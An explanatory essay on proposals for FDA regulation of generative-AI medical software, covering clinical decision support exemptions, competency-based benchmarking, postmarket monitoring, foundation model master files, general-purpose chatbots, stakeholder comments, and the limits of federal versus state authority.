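Gottlieb (2025) makes this case in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, published on the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He wants the FDA to return to its policies of 2017 to 2019, when he was commissioner. The agency would look at how software presents its analysis to clinicians, and would not count sophisticated analysis or varied data sources against the software. Tools that add to what a clinician knows, without making autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions, would need no review before sale.

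He is mainly interested in AI inside electronic medical records, where a model could combine a patient's test results, imaging reports and consultation notes. He cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians, but giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. He thinks this was partly because they had to open the chatbot in a separate portal.

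Gottlieb was criticizing the 2022 guidance, and the FDA has since relaxed some of the rules he disliked. His concern that a single AI function could turn a whole record system into a device also seems exaggerated, because the FDA judges each function separately.

The main objection to his proposal is that doctors do not reliably catch AI mistakes. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians with AI training did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Building a model into the medical record would make its advice easier to use, even when that advice is wrong.

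Gottlieb's plan partly addresses this. Makers would have to meet FDA criteria for design and validation, and the agency would use data from everyday practice to check that the tools improve decisions. But the FDA could not impose either condition on software that is not a device. The plan would work better if these tools remained devices and the FDA exempted them only from review before sale.

### Regulating by risk

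The four criteria do not follow risk very closely. Software that suggests a cream for a photographed rash is a device, while software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can avoid regulation if it shows its sources. A risk-based line would depend on what the output does and how much harm an error could cause. The FDA's discussion paper already grades devices on two such scales, but not to decide what counts as a device.

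The best argument for that change is that showing the basis for advice does not make the advice safe. A citation may not support the sentence it follows, and a doctor who sees every input to a risk score still cannot tell whether the score is accurate.

But the present rule gives developers a reason to make their tools easier to check. If showing the basis for its advice no longer affected a tool's regulatory status, the maker of the chemotherapy software would face the same regulation whether or not it supplied the study reports, as it does in the EU. A better risk-based rule would count a genuine chance to review the advice as lowering the risk. Congress has already written a similar test, which the Secretary of Health and Human Services applies before returning an excluded function to device status. Making that the general test would require a new statute.

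The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales as a guide to managing risk and deciding how much evidence a device needs, but opposes using them as a new classification system. It says the FDA should first decide whether a function is a device. It also calls for worked examples, because two manufacturers could otherwise rate similar products differently.

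The Chamber warns that companies will design around any sharp boundary instead of reducing the risk. This is a fair criticism of a grid, but it applies to the current criteria too. A developer can already turn a device into unregulated software by adding a second drug to the answer.

### Testing models more like doctors

Manufacturers usually test software on a representative sample of possible inputs and outputs. The discussion paper says the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative AI. Medical exams have a similar limit, since they can't include every patient a doctor will meet. The FDA is therefore considering a competency-based approach, in which a device would have to demonstrate the abilities its purpose requires.

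Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the paper cites two studies that propose a more ambitious approach, modeling regulation on medical training. This would include licensure exams, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting. The FDA would adapt the idea to device law.

The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the finished product through a large number of tests without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

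| Group | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended purpose, and admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowing current guidelines, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses, and communicating clearly |
| Generalizability | Giving consistent answers to reworded questions, and working well for different groups of people |
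| Agentic competence | Planning tasks safely, noticing when a tool fails, and letting a person check before an irreversible step |

Some tests would penalize excessive caution by marking a device down for refusing questions within its purpose. Hall Render notes that the FDA is also considering the harm from sending people to emergency care unnecessarily, including anxiety, wasted resources and a gradual loss of trust.

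The second stage, clinical confirmation, would show how the device performs in more realistic conditions. Innolitics describes five methods, in order of increasing rigor:

1. running the device on past patients' data;
2. shadow deployment, in which it processes current cases but nobody uses its output for care;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. having clinicians judge its output on real cases; and
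5. a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment.

Riskier devices would need more of this evidence, and not every device would need a prospective study. For the pneumonia tool, a benchmark might introduce falling blood pressure in the fourth message to see whether the model recognizes possible sepsis. A hospital could then run the tool in shadow mode for several months and compare its answers with what its doctors did.

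### How good is good enough?

The FDA must also decide what to compare a device with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options from the paper: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice".

Suppose the median doctor agrees with such a panel in 80% of cases and the model agrees in 85%. The model does better than the typical doctor but still disagrees with the experts in 15% of cases. The percentages also don't measure how serious the disagreements are. If the doctors' errors are mostly choosing a slightly worse antibiotic, while the model sometimes misses sepsis, the model could be more dangerous despite its higher score.

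Lenz identifies a gap at an earlier step, the specification of what the device should do. Manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from this specification, but the paper does not explain how to write one for a product with such varied outputs. She also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the checks that a device meets its specification and its users' needs.

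The Chamber dislikes the term "competency" because it suggests a general, humanlike ability. It wants tests of defined tasks, such as gathering information about a patient or recognizing when to escalate care. This concern is reasonable. An examiner can infer a lot about a doctor from a limited exam because the doctor has also spent years training with patients. A model may pass the same exam but fail at something the examiner would never think to test in a person.

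Exams also don't measure how well a model works when ordinary people use it. In the Oxford trial, the models named a relevant condition far more often alone than when members of the public used them. The FDA's plan to test the finished device instead of the model alone should help, as should test conversations with actors playing patients. But an actor who has learned a patient's symptoms may describe them more completely than a frightened patient would, so the tests should also include ordinary users.

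Innolitics reports that the paper warns about public benchmarks, partly because a model may have been trained on the questions. The paper also considers letting a language model grade the device's answers if it is independent of both the device's manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. That would make very large tests affordable, but models from different companies may make the same mistakes, so human experts would still need to check a sample of the grades.

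### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the original benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. Digital Health Insights explains that drift can result from changes in the patients, the data or the underlying model.

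Innolitics, which helps companies develop medical software and get it through the FDA, strongly favors this trade. It argues that a study done before sale tests one version of a product on one group of people, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted.

If a chatbot made a dangerous error in one of every 2,000 conversations, a study of 300 conversations would have only about a 14% chance of including even one such error. A million conversations after sale would contain about 500. The study would probably miss the problem, and hundreds of patients could receive the bad advice before monitoring revealed it.

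Someone also has to notice the errors. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 of those million conversations at random, they would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one error. The FDA asks whether automated supervisors could do some of this review. A supervising model could check every conversation, but its manufacturer would have to show that it detects the errors that matter.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade. Its guidance already allows data collected after sale to resolve some uncertainty about new devices, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

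The trade seems reasonable for a tool whose mistakes are minor or easy to reverse. It is much harder to defend for a chatbot that tells patients whether chest pain can wait until morning, because a patient could die before anyone notices a problem.

### Master files for foundation models

A company that builds a medical product on another company's foundation model may know little about how the developer trained the model or when it will change. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary foundation model device master file. The developer would give the FDA confidential information, which device manufacturers could refer to in their own applications with the developer's permission.

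In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to how the FDA handles drug ingredients. A company that makes gel capsules can tell the agency how it produces them without revealing the process to the drug company that buys them.

According to Innolitics, a file could cover the model's architecture, training data origins, known failures in health care, performance for different groups and safeguards. It could also include a commitment to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorize the model for medical use, so each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective.

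The commitment about updates could be especially useful. If the developer changed the model, the pneumonia tool might start naming one antibiotic instead of three, even though the tool's maker had changed nothing. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate advance notice and the right to keep using a fixed version of the model.

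The plan's weakness is that developers do not have to take part. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose", and a developer that earns most of its money outside medicine may not want the extra work. Innolitics hopes a file will help developers attract medical customers.

Even a complete file would not help the clinician using the tool, because its contents would be confidential. The FDA could use it to assess a regulated device, but it could not help unregulated software meet Criterion 4, which depends on what the clinician can review.

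### Bringing in general-purpose chatbots

None of these changes would affect a chatbot that stays outside device law because its maker disclaims any medical purpose. Owens considers such chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. The simplest way to bring them under device law would be to make a chatbot's status depend on what people actually use it for.

The best argument for drawing the line differently for generative AI is consistency. Under the present rules, a small company that builds a careful symptom checker may need FDA authorization, while a much larger company can answer the same questions for millions of people without it. The small company is at a disadvantage because it was open about its product's medical purpose.

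One difficulty is where to set the threshold. A symptom app with 50,000 users is used entirely for medical purposes. A chatbot with a billion users might answer far more health questions, even if only 5% of its use is medical. A threshold based on the share of medical use would exclude the chatbot, but one based on the number of health questions would also cover search engines.

A more serious difficulty is that the cheapest way for companies to comply might be to make their chatbots refuse medical questions, which would leave many people with a worse source of information or none. The FDA would also need to review products that change often and have no defined group of patients.

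The FDA could avoid some of this with a narrower rule. It could treat only certain functions as devices, such as choosing a dose for a particular person or advising whether someone needs emergency care, when the maker knows that people regularly use the chatbot this way. General explanations of illness would stay unregulated. The FDA could then offer enforcement discretion to companies that pass independent safety tests and publish the results. This approach would require the FDA to say openly that some functions of popular chatbots are devices, which it has so far avoided doing.

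### What did commenters ask for?

The FDA accepted comments on the discussion paper until 19 October 2026. It received more than 500, offering widely varied advice, according to RAPS. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The Chamber, whose members include both device manufacturers and foundation model providers, asked the FDA in a letter not to presume that software is riskier because patients use it. It contrasted a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is sound, but the second kind of tool most needs a rule. The Chamber also wants industry and standards organizations to help write the tests. They have useful expertise, but companies should not be able to set the passing scores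 for their own products.

Provider groups told the FDA that manufacturers should be responsible for performance, Vaidya reports. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, according to its press release.

The American Hospital Association submitted its recommendations on the day of the deadline, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). In earlier comments on AI devices generally, it had asked the FDA to focus monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address the shortage of resources and infrastructure for that monitoring, 24x7 reports. The shortage matters for any plan that postpones evidence gathering until after devices are sold, because small hospitals may have nobody to do the work.

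Some groups had taken positions before the paper appeared. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its regulatory pathways. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) largely agreed with AdvaMed, asking the FDA to try its existing frameworks first and adapt them only if they proved too rigid.

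### Does testing competence regulate the practice of medicine?

States license and discipline doctors, and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. If the FDA examines whether software is as competent as a doctor, it may seem to be taking over the states' job. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and worry about confusion between regulators. Some members of the FDA's digital health advisory committee had earlier asked whether the agency should be involved at all, according to RAPS.

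The objection that FDA review would regulate the practice of medicine is weaker than it sounds. Federal law protects practitioners' freedom to use a legally marketed device as they judge best for a patient, but that protection does not exempt the device from review. The FDA has also long assessed products that do part of a doctor's work. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, software that screens for a diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Comparing such software with expert doctors tests whether it works without dictating how doctors practice.

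The objection is stronger when software acts independently, because a state may then apply its own rules about who can provide care. Utah has allowed an AI system to take part in renewing prescriptions, while Illinois prohibits AI therapy without a licensed professional. Passing an FDA competency test would not give software a medical license, so a developer might have to satisfy both the state and the FDA.

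Leaving regulation entirely to the states would mean up to fifty different tests of the same model. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies could face a patchwork of rules. Peter Elkin, a professor at the University at Buffalo, told the FDA's committee that local governance is probably more important than national governance because values are often local. Both can be right because a national regulator is better placed to test whether a model calculates doses correctly, while a hospital is better placed to decide who may act on those calculations.

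The FDA leaves open whether the paper's ideas fit existing law. Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before sale fit, but that some of the monitoring may require new authority. The current quality rules require further verification when a device's design changes, but a generative model's performance can decline without a design change. The FDA can order surveillance of some devices after sale, but a general system of repeated examinations would go further. The FDA has had less room to interpret its powers broadly since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

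Formal policy may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy partly through decisions on individual products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with unregulated uses until the FDA clarifies its expectations, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

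### Where the sides really disagree

Much of the argument for exempting decision support assumes that clinicians check its output. The experiments suggest that only some do, depending on their experience and on how convincing the sources look. A company that wants an exemption because clinicians can catch its tool's mistakes could put deliberate mistakes into a simulated version and measure how many they catch. Criterion 4 does not require such a test, since it depends only on what the maker intends.

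The Chamber agrees with the FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that tells someone what to do does not make it less directive. The dispute is over whether a disclaimer can show that a whole product has no medical purpose. Chatbot makers rely on disclaimers for this, while critics point to what people ask and what the chatbot answers. The company's own records of those conversations are better evidence of how the product works than a sentence in its terms of use.

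The proposals also place the burden of errors on different people. Testing before sale puts the burden on the developer first, and patients may have to wait for a tool that would have helped them. Monitoring after sale brings the tool to patients sooner but exposes the earliest users to undiscovered errors. A wide exemption leaves more of the checking to doctors, who may also be sued when they miss something.
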